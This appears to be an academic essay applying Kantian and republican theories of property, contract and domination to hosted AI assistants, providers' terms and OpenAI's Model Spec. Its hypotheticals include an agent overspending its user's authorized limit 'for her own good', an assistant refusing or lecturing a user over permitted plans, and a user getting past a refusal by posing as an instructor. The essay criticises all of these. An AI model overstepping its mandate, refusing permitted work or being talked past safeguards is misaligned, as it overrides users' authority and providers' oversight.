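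This test may count too much as part of a person's mind. Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, argues that Carter and Palermos's account faces the "cognitive bloat" objection that it makes minds absurdly large. When Mara haggles with the boat's seller, each keeps adjusting to what the other says, which looks like a feedback loop. Carter and Palermos would need to either accept that the seller is part of her mind or explain why he isn't.

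The feeling behind the argument is nonetheless real. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), which discusses Carter and Palermos, describes a computer virus that felt to its victim like an assault on his person, though in law it was an offence against his property. Palermos has since defended the broader claim in a book, *Cyborg Rights*. Capriati's *Review of Cyborg Rights* (2026) criticizes the book for treating stored data too much like thoughts. Capriati imagines a climber caught on a mountain in the dark, who might rather lose his hazy memory of the way down than the precise route on his phone. Even so, Capriati doubts that tampering with the phone should have the same legal consequences as manipulating the climber's mind through torture.

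On Ripstein's view, it may not matter much whether we call the attack an assault, because someone who wrecks Mara's laptop wrongs her either way. Ruiz Rivera similarly argues that "extended assault" either just renames the offence or wrongly assumes that the right against assault protects people more strongly than the right against property damage. The damage may still be much worse when Mara depends on the laptop, but we can explain this by her interest in what it lets her do.

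The label would matter more if someone else owned the device. If an assistant on a provider's computers were literally part of Mara's person, the provider might have no right to switch it off, despite owning the computers. The main question for the argument is therefore whether Mara's reliance on a thing can give her a right to it when someone else owns it.

### Whether reliance creates a right

Suppose Otto writes his notes in a ledger that belongs to his landlord. The ledger does everything for him that his own notebook did, so if the notebook was part of his mind, the ledger is too. If the landlord asks for it back, decency surely requires giving Otto time to copy his notes, and the law might too. But it is hard to see how writing in the ledger could have made it Otto's.

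Clark and Chalmers, writing for a different purpose, give an even clearer example when they say that a person's beliefs might be embodied in a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator. Nobody would infer that a client owns his accountant, or that she wrongs him by retiring after proper notice. Even if he relied on her so completely that he couldn't manage his affairs without her, he would have no right to make her stay. So the fact that something is part of a person's mind in this sense doesn't give him a right to it.

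Otto's habits can't cancel his landlord's right to the ledger. If they could, Otto could impose a duty on his landlord by acting alone, and Kant's principle of equality rules out such a one-sided power. A defender therefore can't treat the accountant as a special case on the ground that she is a person with rights of her own and a ledger is not. Similarly, Mara might steer home every evening by the light on a neighbour's porch and come to depend on it completely. If the neighbour turns it off to save electricity, he changes the world in which she acts but takes nothing of hers.

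The law sometimes lets long use become a right. In some places, people who have openly crossed a field for many years may acquire a right of way. But a public rule sets how long that takes, and an owner can usually prevent it by giving them permission. Mara uses a hosted assistant by permission from the start, so the comparison doesn't help her much.

A device inside the body is a harder case. Suppose Mara leases a brain implant that does some of her remembering for her. The company may own the implant, but it wouldn't be entitled to repossess it by surgery without her consent, and it might not be entitled to switch it off remotely either. On Douglas's account, someone can trespass on a person's body without touching her if he significantly alters its state by means that don't go through her mind, provided she hasn't waived or forfeited her right. One of Douglas's examples is a host who lowers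 a sleeping guest's dangerously high blood oxygen by drawing air from the room. This improves the guest's health but is still a trespass. Switching off the implant might be a trespass for the same reason.

The right to one's body already explains this case, so we don't need to suppose that people's minds extend into their devices. It also explains why an assistant on a screen is different. If a provider shuts it down, Mara may be upset and her heart may race, but only because she understands what has happened. Douglas doubts that truthfully warning a man about an escaped lion is a trespass, even though the warning raises his stress hormones. He is less sure about methods that bypass a person's reasons or are hard to resist, such as certain manipulative designs in software and games. If those can be trespasses, a provider might wrong Mara by manipulating her through an assistant, even if she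 has no title to it.

Reliance can matter when somebody has invited it. If a provider promised to keep the assistant running for a year and Mara planned her voyage around it, she could complain if the provider withdrew the assistant after a month. But her right would come from the promise and would last only for the agreed year.

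## The view that the assistant is the provider's means

Most people use a hosted assistant instead of running one on their own laptops. When Mara asks it a question, her phone sends the question to a data centre, where the provider's computers run the provider's model to produce an answer. The phone is the only part of this system that she owns. The provider can therefore claim the same authority over the assistant that Mara claims over her boat, and on Ripstein's account it would not have to use that authority wisely.

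### What the provider owns

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, writes this claim into its contract with individual users. Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, 2026, the company and its affiliates "own all rights, title, and interest in and to the Services". The user keeps her rights in what she types, and OpenAI assigns her whatever rights it has in the answers. She may use the service as long as she follows the terms, but she may not copy it, lease it out or try to extract the model.

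If that is right about ownership, the provider may decline to let others use the assistant. An owner need not use her property to help anyone, because failing to help is nonfeasance. Ripstein's central examples of an owner's authority include keeping land idle for future development and haggling over the price with someone who could make better use of it. A provider exercises the same sort of authority when it reserves its best model for its own researchers, charges more than Mara can pay, or won't help with solo voyages because its managers think them foolish. Its reason need not be any better than Mara's reason for keeping her umbrella to herself.

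A hosted assistant also keeps running only if people pay for electricity, replace failed chips and repair the software. If Mara owned the assistant as she owns her boat, and could insist that it keep answering, her ownership would include a claim on all this work. Nobody is born with a claim on other people's work, and Kant denies (6:271) that anyone can acquire one by acting alone. This is probably the provider's best argument, because it doesn't depend on how the law assigns property in software.

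By the same argument, users can wrong providers. Suppose Mara knows that the provider excludes solo voyages, and gets a sailing plan anyway by pretending to be a coastguard instructor. Even if the plan is sound and costs the provider only a fraction of a cent, she has used the provider's computers for an end it had refused to adopt, much as the napper used someone else's bed. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to bypass its protective measures. The wrong seems tiny, but anyone who thinks the rigger wronged Mara should probably accept that she wronged the provider.

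### A right to what someone else does

Whatever Mara has in a hosted assistant must therefore come from an agreement. Kant defines a contract (6:271) as an act of two people's united choice by which something passes from one to the other. It takes four steps (6:272). First, one party makes an offer and the other approves it, which is only negotiation. They make the contract when one then promises and the other accepts.

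The difficulty, for Kant, is that a person who makes a promise could change his mind before the other party accepts it, however short the interval. People have tried to close this gap with ceremonies, such as shaking hands or breaking a straw that both parties hold, but Kant thinks no ceremony can. He argues that we have to understand the promise and the acceptance as one joint act, even though the parties speak one after the other. If he is right, neither party can change the agreement alone.

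A promisee acquires the promisor's deed, but not yet the thing promised (6:273–274). In Kant's example, a buyer who leads a horse straight to his own stable owns it, and everyone must leave it alone. If he leaves it with the seller, without any further arrangement about possession, he doesn't yet own it and has only a right that the seller hand it over. He is still richer than before, because he can now require something of the seller.

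The provider keeps possession of the assistant and delivers answers to the subscriber, and each answer becomes hers when it arrives. For the rest of the month, she has a right to further performance, which she holds only against the provider. If another customer buys so much of the provider's capacity that her requests fail, she can complain to the provider but not to the other customer.

Kant draws a similar conclusion about tenants (6:290–291). He accepts the old rule that a sale breaks a lease, so the new owner of a house may evict the tenant after the usual notice, unless the tenant has had the lease registered against the house. OpenAI reserves the right to transfer its side of the agreement to a successor, but users may not transfer theirs. If a buyer took over a provider's computers but not its promises, Mara would have to pursue the company that made them, whereas a boat she owned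 would still be hers if the boatyard were sold.

### Renting a thing, hiring work and giving a mandate

In his table of contracts (6:284–286), Kant groups contracts by who gains. Only one side gains from a gratuitous contract, such as a gift or a free loan, while both sides gain from what he calls an onerous one. Pledges and guarantees form a separate group because they only secure what someone is already owed. Among onerous contracts, he distinguishes exchanges, such as sales, from hire. Hire covers renting out a thing, letting someone use one's powers for a wage, and taking on a mandate, which is a commission to conduct another person's affairs in his place and in his name.

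If Mara rents a boat for a week, she has the boat. She picks the course, and the owner can't come aboard to change it, though she must respect any limits they agreed on and return the boat. Someone who rents a computer in a data centre and loads an open-weight model onto it is in nearly the same position. But a customer of an ordinary chat service never takes control of a machine, and the same model may be answering thousands of other people. Even when OpenAI supplies software for a customer's own computers, its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, 2026, grant a limited licence and require the customer to delete every copy when the term ends.

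Chat fits the contract for work better. Only a person can make a promise, so the worker must be the provider, not the assistant. The provider resembles a laundry that washes customers' shirts in its own machines. A customer asks for what she wants and gets clean shirts back, but she gets no share in the machines and no say over what else goes into them. The laundry may also decline to wash leather. Kant's rule that hired work must be of a definite kind and amount protects labourers from employers, and here it protects the provider. Mara has bought answers of a certain kind, up to some limit, so the company doesn't have to do whatever she asks.

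Pascoe argues in *A Kantian Theory of Employment, or How Domestic Right Structures Contemporary Work* that Kant developed contract right to make sense of "free" workers who were formally their employers' equals but materially dependent on them. With a chat service, the customer may instead depend on the provider. That dependence may be grounds for a serious complaint about the relationship, but the customer is still hiring work rather than renting a thing.

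An agent that spends, books and edits can act in a person's name, which a laundry does not do. If Mara authorized it to accept the seller's price in her name and it does so, she has bought a boat. Kant calls this arrangement a mandate. He contrasts it with looking after someone's affairs in their place but not in their name, without a commission, as when a neighbour has an absent owner's roof mended. The rigger was in much the same position as the neighbour, except that he knew Mara would have said no.

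An agent without choice can accept neither a mandate nor an employment contract. Either the provider accepts the mandate and carries it out by machine, or Mara conducts her own affairs with the help of a hired service. OpenAI leans towards treating the user as the one who acts. In its service terms on "dots and related agentic features", it tells her she decides "what access, authority, and instructions" the agents get and is responsible for what they do. She must set limits, supervise in proportion to the possible consequences, watch her accounts and report payment errors to her bank.

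This arrangement weakens the provider's case. If Mara has to pay for the boat because buying it was her act, the decision to buy must have been hers too. A provider can't treat her as the buyer when the agent follows her instructions and then claim the decision for itself when it would rather she kept her money. If it built the agent to disregard what she says about her savings, we would have to impute the result to the provider. OpenAI claims no such power in its terms on agents. Its position is consistent, but only because it leaves authority over the user's affairs with the user.

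### Who may instruct the assistant

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Under the version of October 27, 2025, a model was to obey users and developers (the businesses that build products on it) except in specific categories that called for a refusal or a safer partial answer. OpenAI admitted that harmful instructions were especially difficult because empowering the user then conflicts directly with preventing harm. One of its examples was a user asking for instructions on self-harm.

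In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, dated March 25, 2026, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It prefers a chain of command, an order of priority among instructions, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". A Kantian would welcome this, because a model that obeyed only the instructions it judged beneficial would be a small version of the paternal government, even if its judgments were usually good.

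OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the rewrite as an effort to help models exercise good judgment where their instructions run out. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. This is roughly what we would expect if chat is hired work, where the business defines the service and the customer says what she wants from it.

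The new Spec is fairly close to Kant on a user's unwise choices. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it may not act as if she had already changed her mind because it predicts she will. This is the rule Wright wanted for the patient who refuses treatment out of fear. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a model comparing job offers may use the person's earlier remark that she likes predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets her correct it.

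In one example, a user has told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a chocolate cake, the model checks with her and places the order if she confirms. thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more tightly than this. A Kantian can explain why an instruction alone doesn't bind the person who gives it. When Mara tells an assistant to stop her from spending, nobody acquires a right that she not spend, so she can take the instruction back. If she wants to be bound, she can contract for it, as savers do when they put money in an account that requires ninety days' notice. thezvi is right that a provider could sell such a commitment, but the provider should not infer from an instruction about sweets that the user has agreed to one.

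On these principles, OpenAI's assistant would probably warn Mara about the forecast and keep helping her find her boat. But the OpenAI terms that bind her allow the company to suspend an account if someone's use of the service "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". Mara is one of its users, so OpenAI can withdraw over a risk that only she would run. Mill might object that this is a kind of pressure. On the Kantian view, a company that stops lending its own means to her voyage doesn't decide what her means are for, provided it hasn't promised to continue.

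The Spec is probably not such a promise. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect it. The terms of use also include a clause that makes them and any service-specific terms the entire agreement between the company and the user. If the assistant lectured Mara and refused to help, she could say that OpenAI had failed to build what it described, but she would have more trouble showing a breach of contract. Consumer law in some countries, however, treats a company's public statements as part of the bargain.

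Anthropic, a rival company, has a constitution for its assistant Claude. thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. The difference is important for how to build an assistant, but it matters less for who gets to decide something. Having a kind master did not make Ripstein's slave independent. Similarly, an assistant with an admirable character would still need Mara's permission to spend her money.

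Sometimes a third party also has control over the user's account. If Mara signs up with her work email, OpenAI may, after notifying her, add her account to her employer's business account. The employer's administrator can then read its contents and restrict her access. For a work account, this is no stranger than an employer's control of a company van, but it makes the account unsuitable for planning a voyage she wants to keep private.

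### Changing the terms partway through

Suppose that in January Mara pays for a year of an assistant that the provider has agreed will plan voyages, including solo ones. In April the provider decides that solo voyages are too dangerous and posts new terms that exclude them. It still owns the computers, but it can't justify the change by ownership alone, because it used its authority as an owner to make her a promise. Mara would make the same kind of promise if she chartered out her boat for the summer. If she came to doubt the charterer's seamanship in July, that wouldn't entitle her to take the boat back.

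The provider will reply that she agreed to changes. OpenAI reserves the right to change its terms and services. It gives at least thirty days' notice of changes that materially harm the user, makes other changes effective as soon as it posts them, and tells anyone who disagrees to stop using the service. People can agree to let one side adjust the details, as when a ferry company reserves the right to alter its timetable. But if this power had no limits, the provider would have promised only to do whatever it later chose. Lawyers call such a promise illusory because it leaves the other party with nothing to enforce. The clause is therefore compatible with a contract only if the service has some core that the provider can't remove while keeping the price.

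OpenAI respects this idea more fully for prices than for the service itself. A price increase takes effect only at the subscriber's next renewal, so she can cancel first, but OpenAI can make a harmful change to the service on only thirty days' notice. If OpenAI discontinues its services, it refunds whatever the user has prepaid and not used, but payments are otherwise non-refundable unless the law requires a refund. A monthly subscriber loses little under these terms. Someone who had prepaid for a year under the same terms might have to choose, partway through, between a service she didn't order and leaving without a refund.

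Courts might well give her more than the wording does. On Kant's account, she should get back at least the unused part of her money, since the provider would otherwise keep payment for work it had decided not to do. If the provider could easily go on planning voyages until December, she could fairly ask for that instead. A user who pays nothing has a weaker claim, because her arrangement looks more like a free loan with no fixed term, which the lender can usually end when he likes.

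### The user's accounts and files

The dentist presumably owned his drill and his fluoride, but that gave him no authority over his patient's teeth. Likewise, owning an agent gives the provider no authority over the user's property that the agent works on. The provider may decide that its agent will never log in to anyone's bank. But if it offers that service and Mara gives the agent access to her account to pay for a boat, the money is still hers, so the provider may not have the agent lock it away for her own good.

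The idea of a mandate helps here because a mandate has limits, and a benefit to the user doesn't extend them. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Spec in which an agent, before booking a business trip to London, sets out a plan with a $4,000 ceiling and a twenty-four-hour time limit. It may not then exceed those limits, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. If Mara had authorized $30,000, an agent that spent $31,000 on a much safer boat would be making the same mistake as the dentist.

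In another example, a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring bills under $5,000 without asking. The supplier's bank details then change, and the model has to pause to check. Doing so stays within her instructions rather than overriding them, even though she had said not to ask. She gave permission to pay her supplier, and a new account number is a reason to doubt that the money would go there.

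A mandate can't include anything the user has no right to do herself. If a user tells the model to use any means to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled, and the model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, it may not invent a death in the family. It has to report that it failed and ask whether she will pay. thezvi notes a related rule against getting round a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. We should expect this if authority comes from the user, because she can't give an agent authority she doesn't have, and the agent can't pass on authority it didn't receive.

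Instructions also leave gaps. In an example that thezvi quotes, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation in her email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to order without mentioning the allergy or to add an allergy note without asking her. The model should ask whether she wants the note. The example seems odd to thezvi because pad thai normally comes with peanuts, but it still illustrates delegated authority well, since the note would pass on medical information she had given to a different restaurant.

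Side effects raise a similar question, since an agent that tidies Mara's folders may delete the only copy of a chart. The October revision made controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, and Infobae reports that it also brought clearer guidance on authorization. Users can explicitly set aside user-level principles, which is why thezvi regrets the change. The change seems right when the files at risk are Mara's own, because it is her decision whether tidy folders are worth a lost chart. But she can't waive the principle on behalf of a colleague whose files are on the same drive.

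The parties to a contract can also agree in advance who bears a loss. OpenAI's terms of use limit its total liability, where the law allows, to $100 or what the user paid for the service over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. If Mara had paid $200 and a faulty agent sent her savings of $30,000 to a stranger, she might recover only $200 from the company. People may agree to bear some of the risk that a service makes mistakes, though Mara would be bearing a very large share. But she doesn't agree to let the provider decide where her savings go by accepting a low limit on compensation for mistakes.

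The provider may also want to stop partway through the service. A laundry can refuse to wash any more shirts, but it has to return the ones it has. Similarly, if a provider closes Mara's account, she has no right to further answers unless it promised them, but she has a strong claim to a chance to collect the logs and passwords she stored there. Files are easier to return than shirts because they can be copied. Under OpenAI's terms, she still owns what she put in, but the company disclaims any warranty that content will not be lost, so a careful user would keep her own copy.

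A provider could try to extend its authority by contract, with a term allowing it to hold any payment it considered dangerous to the customer. If Mara understood the term and chose it as a safeguard, the provider would be acting on her decision when it held the money for the boat, as her bank does when it enforces a notice period. But if the term arrived in an update months after she had connected her account, her continued use of the service would not be consent to it, just as sitting in the dentist's chair was not consent to fluoride.

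## The view that dependence on a provider is itself unfreedom

Suppose the provider keeps all its promises to Mara and never touches her savings, but by next year her bank, the boatyards and the harbour office deal with the public only through assistants. If the few companies that run assistants then decided not to help with solo voyages, she couldn't buy a boat, even though nobody had taken anything from her. Many people would still call her unfree, because a handful of owners would be deciding what she could do. Republican theory, which dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to any modern party, explains why that judgment might be right.

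### Pettit's account of domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who did much to revive this tradition, thinks a person is free only if nobody dominates her. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices as it pleases and without penalty. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) takes this definition from a 1996 article by Pettit. One of his examples is someone who heaps praise on a bad-tempered partner to avoid an outburst. The partner may never interfere, but he could do so whenever he liked without answering to anybody.

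Pettit and Ripstein agree that a slave with a kind master is unfree, and that some interference leaves a person free. Taylor (2016) describes someone who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice. If he asks for it back immediately and she refuses, she doesn't dominate him, because she is acting on interests he has avowed. For the same reason, the bank doesn't dominate Mara when it enforces the notice period on her savings.

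In Hamilton's version of the example, an alcoholic may be grateful to someone for locking up his drink. Hamilton thinks this is compatible with freedom because it protects the man's ability to choose sobriety. This seems to be a weaker safeguard than Taylor's. If improving someone's position were enough, the rigger could say that he had improved Mara's. A Kantian would accept locking up the drink only if the drinker had asked for it.

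Pettit also says that freedom requires both open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door", or jam it or hide it, more or less with impunity. An assistant could hide a door by leaving certain boatyards out of its search results, which could keep Mara away from them without her noticing.

### Digital domination

Hamilton applies Pettit's definition mainly to the algorithms that select advertisements and social media posts. In one case, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window in case ring advertisements appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has stopped him from shopping, but he has changed his behaviour because of what the algorithm might do. In a larger case, researchers working with Facebook made people's feeds more positive or more negative, and their posts shifted in the same direction. Hamilton concedes that recent research has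 eased some fears about social media, but he thinks the companies still dominate their users because they could steer users at any time and users have no good way to hold them to account.

The reasoning in the ring example seems to count too many cases as domination. A man who hides a ring from his talkative sister also changes his behaviour because of what she might do, and she could spoil the surprise without penalty, but it would be odd to say that she dominates him. The advertiser differs from the sister because it tracks him through his own devices. If he never agreed to that, Ripstein too could object that the advertiser was using the man's means for its own ends.

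One of Hamilton's cases involves an assistant. Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI ended the bid by blocking his access. Hamilton grants that this may seem reasonable, but he objects that a company was deciding who could stand for election, and that governments do little to oversee such decisions.

On this account, the company, not the program, dominates people. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms could reduce domination in government, partly because they have no will of their own. But Sparks and Jayaram recognize that an algorithm can transmit the will of its creators, for example when a bank uses one to decide who gets a loan. This agrees with the Kantian view of the assistant as a thing through which one person may wrong another.

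### Refusing a service

A Kantian would say that OpenAI decided only what its own computers would do. Miller lost the use of a tool that belonged to someone else, but he could still spend his own money and ask people to vote for him. Being able to refuse others the use of one's things does not by itself give one power over theirs. The kind master controls the slave's own hands. A provider that stops serving Mara can upset her plans, but it has no authority over her hands or her savings.

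Pettit's definition doesn't draw this distinction, because it depends on whether someone can interfere with a choice, not on whose means he would use. If every power to refuse counted as a power to interfere, nearly everyone who buys or sells would be dominated. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) similarly argues that if the mere possibility of arbitrary interference makes people unfree, markets put the vast majority of people in the position of slaves.

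A republican can reply that a shopkeeper who turns a customer away loses a sale, and the customer can go next door. This reply fits Pettit's view, since he worries about doorkeepers who can act with little or no loss to themselves. The reply limits the problem to firms without serious rivals, and *Freedom as non-domination and antitrust policies* argues that it isn't clear that even monopolies dominate people.

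Hamilton considers the objection that users can simply leave. He answers that companies collect data through services so basic that avoiding them would mean disconnecting from the internet almost entirely, even for work. He adds that people who leave still live under politicians and laws that other users' feeds helped to produce. These answers are reasonable for advertising and social media, but they apply to assistants only if a particular provider is similarly hard to do without.

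The Kantian distinction seems right for ordinary refusals. It would be less convincing as a defence of a world in which Mara couldn't reach a boatyard without some company's permission. Ripstein himself doesn't think respecting everyone's property is always enough.

### Zanitelli's charge against Ripstein

Ripstein says the state must relieve poverty even when no one's wrongdoing caused it. *Freedom as Non-Domination and Private Law's Autonomy* (Zanitelli, 2022) quotes his explanation that a poor person "cannot use his or her own body", or even occupy space, without someone else's permission. Everyone has some purposes that depend on other people's choices, but all of a poor person's purposes do.

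In the journal *Law, Ethics and Philosophy*, Zanitelli argues that Ripstein uses two conceptions of freedom as non-domination. A person has legal freedom when a system of private law lets her use what is hers for her own ends, consistently with the same freedom for others. She has factual freedom when she can pursue ends without depending on other people's choices. A hermit in a fertile valley could have factual freedom without any law. A beggar in a well-run state might have legal freedom, since nobody may take her coat, but lack factual freedom. Private law can't rule this out, because a series of lawful sales, or bad luck, can leave someone with almost nothing.

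Ebels-Duggan had already accused Ripstein of moving between an official, normative idea of freedom and an unofficial, descriptive one. Zanitelli thinks Ripstein accepts both and gives priority to the descriptive one, because a state can't claim to act for everyone if some of its citizens are wholly dependent on others. If so, the state might have to change the rules of property and contract to prevent dependence, as well as using taxes and benefits. Zanitelli concludes that private law then serves an external goal, as it does for economists who want it to maximize wealth, which is a result Ripstein had hoped to avoid. *Private Wrongs* seems to support Zanitelli, since Ripstein there allows the state to replace parts of tort law with social insurance.

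Zanitelli is right that we can't detect this dependence by reading a list of people's rights, but it is less clear that private law becomes a mere instrument. A limit on what the state may enforce is different from a goal that it must promote as far as possible. A state might refuse to enforce a system in which some people couldn't move without permission, but still settle disputes between neighbours by asking whose land it was. Zanitelli would reply that an external goal still determines when private law may ignore dependence. That may be true, but a Kantian can accept it. Legislators would have to consider how dependent people are, but that dependence wouldn't change who owns a particular field or computer.

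### Ripstein's case for public roads

Suppose private owners hold all the land around Mara's cottage. She can't leave without crossing somebody's field, so she needs a neighbour's permission to go anywhere. Ripstein objects that the neighbour would also control her dealings with other people. If she and a boatbuilder in the next valley wanted to do business, the neighbour could prevent them from meeting, despite having no part in the deal.

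In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein concludes that there must be "a system of public rights of way" connecting every piece of private land to every other. *Access to Public Access to Private Property (Roads?)* (2025), a post on a philosophy course's blog, quotes the passage. *The bounds of our liberties in public space* (2016), from another course blog, quotes his further condition that these rights of way be "open to all as a matter of right". Generous neighbours aren't enough, since Mara would still need their permission each time.

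Even Robert Nozick, a libertarian who defended strong property rights, saw the difficulty. Dominiak, in *Must Right-Libertarians Embrace Easements by Necessity?*, quotes him as writing that "a person might trap another by purchasing the land around him". The buyer could do this without touching the other person or taking anything from him.

Ebels-Duggan objected that neighbours who close their fields only decline to help, like the customer who bought the last quart of milk. Ripstein's remarks on poverty suggest an answer. The shopper without milk can still pursue most of her other purposes, while someone whose neighbours have closed their fields can't pursue any purpose off her own land without their permission. This is a good answer, but it depends on what a person can actually do, so it uses the factual kind of freedom that Zanitelli identified.

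### Whether an assistant resembles a road

Like a road, an assistant can connect people who want to deal with each other. But so can a car, and nobody infers that carmakers must serve everyone. Philosophy News' *Why egalitarian philosophers and the rest of us should be more concerned* explains why roads are different. Roads are convenient, as cars and trains are, but people also depend on them to make up for property law, which has let owners close off most of the other space through which people might move.

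A provider's ownership of its computers doesn't close off anything in this way, and to that extent Mara's assistant resembles a car. If the provider turns her away, she can still telephone a boatyard, as people did before assistants existed.

This could change if other people stopped answering the telephone and accepted messages only from approved assistants. If a single boatyard did so, its owner would have chosen an inconvenient way to meet customers, which he is entitled to do. But if nearly every boatyard, bank and landlord did the same, Mara would need a provider to deal with almost anyone. A provider could then prevent a sale that both she and the seller wanted, much as the neighbour could.

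We would also need to know how many of her purposes depended on the assistant. On a strict reading, Ripstein's test is whether she needs someone's permission to pursue any purpose at all. Losing an assistant today would not come close to putting her in that position, since she could still walk, work, see her friends and sail. But Zanitelli notes that Ripstein doesn't limit poor relief to what people need for biological survival, which suggests that the test can't be quite that strict. Perhaps it is enough that someone can't pursue many of the ends she has reason to value. Losing an assistant might eventually meet that test, but to apply it Ripstein would have to say which ends are valuable, which he has tried to avoid. It seems better to ask whether people can still reach one another without a provider's permission, since that doesn't require us to rank their ends.

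Competition between providers may help less than it seems to. If six neighbours surround Mara's cottage, she can ask any of them for permission to cross their land, but she still has no right to leave. The road argument requires a way through that doesn't depend on any owner's permission. A boatyard that answers the telephone provides one, and so does a capable model that Mara can lawfully run on her own computer. Competition matters more on Pettit's view, because each provider loses something by turning her away.

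### What alternatives users have

The available evidence suggests that users have several alternatives for now. In May 2026, the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose parameters are not public, by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, an overall measure of what models can do, or about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months and 7 points.

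More recent results on particular skills show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from October 16, 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had matched the cyber capabilities that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's four-month average, the lag would be nearly eight months. But the post warns that some hosting companies may run open models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

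An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. On a different index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Still, a lag of eight months would leave Mara with an assistant about as good as the best one available eight months ago. If she was free then, a better model that she can't use doesn't seem to make her unfree now. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success. They also describe growing competition for users.

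The models in these comparisons come from at least five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. Several companies can host the same open model, so there are more possible suppliers than developers. But it also matters whether the suppliers decide independently. If they all adopted the same ban on solo voyages, having many of them would help Mara little.

The cost of running a capable model is a bigger uncertainty, because none of these measures includes it. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, so most people would have to rent a computer or pay a host, and would again need the owner's permission. A smaller model would avoid this, but it would usually be less capable than the open models in these comparisons.

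Knowing the lag is therefore less useful for the road argument than knowing how many banks, clinics, landlords and public offices refuse to deal with people directly. We should also compare the monthly cost of an adequate open model with an ordinary wage, and find out what happens to people after a provider bans them. If most of them switch to another assistant in an afternoon, or manage without one, they aren't in the position of someone whose neighbours have closed every field. If they can't renew a lease or look for work, the comparison with roads becomes much stronger.

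### Why the remedy would be public law

Even if the evidence supported the comparison, Mara couldn't demand service from a provider simply because she needed it. As with Otto and the ledger, one person's reliance on a thing can't by itself put its owner under a duty. Her need also doesn't determine which provider must serve her, or at what price. A landlocked owner who could cross any of six fields has the same problem. A public authority, acting on behalf of everyone, has to choose the route and decide who will pay for it.

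Private law does give some landlocked owners an easement by necessity, which Dominiak discusses. This is a right to cross a neighbour's land when there is no other way out. In common-law countries, courts usually grant it only where both pieces of land once had the same owner, who divided them without providing a way out. Since the right depends on past dealings with the land, a provider that had never dealt with Mara would have no comparable duty to her.

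In *Property and Sovereignty*, Ripstein explains how the law can give a private business a public duty. Common carriers, such as railways, have long had to carry passengers without choosing among them for private reasons. Antidiscrimination laws similarly forbid employers, landlords and other businesses to turn people away because of traits such as race, religion or sex. Ripstein says these laws make service providers "(very minor) public officials", with a mandate to help maintain an economic and political order in which everyone can take part. A landlord who discriminates treats that mandate as his private property, and he wrongs the person he turns away. So Mara could have a complaint of her own against a provider, but a legislature would have to create the duty first.

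Ripstein distinguishes discrimination from poverty. Poor people need resources that they can use for any purpose, so it doesn't matter whose money they receive. Someone who faces discrimination needs to be able to deal with the specific landlord or employer she has chosen. This distinction also helps with complaints about AI assistants. If Mara can't afford a subscription, the state could give her money. If a provider refuses her because of her religion, she needs protection from discrimination, even if ten other providers would serve her. The road argument is needed only if she can't reach other people without an assistant and can't get one without some owner's permission.

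On Ripstein's account, a provider's property rights hold only against other private persons, so a duty to serve imposed by the state would not violate them. He adds that owning a great deal doesn't entitle anyone to special terms from the state. But he denies that private owners merely exercise power delegated by the state. Until a legislature imposes a duty to serve, the provider may refuse to serve Mara, subject to its promises and any existing law.

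A legislature could choose among several remedies. Hamilton quotes Pettit's suggestion that we can reduce domination by protecting the powerless, regulating how the powerful use their resources, or giving the powerless new resources of their own. Public funding for open-weight models would do the last of these. Hamilton also wants people to be able to challenge automated decisions, and he favours supranational institutions because the companies operate across borders. A simpler remedy might be to require banks and public offices to keep answering the telephone, which would reduce people's dependence on assistants without requiring any provider to serve them.

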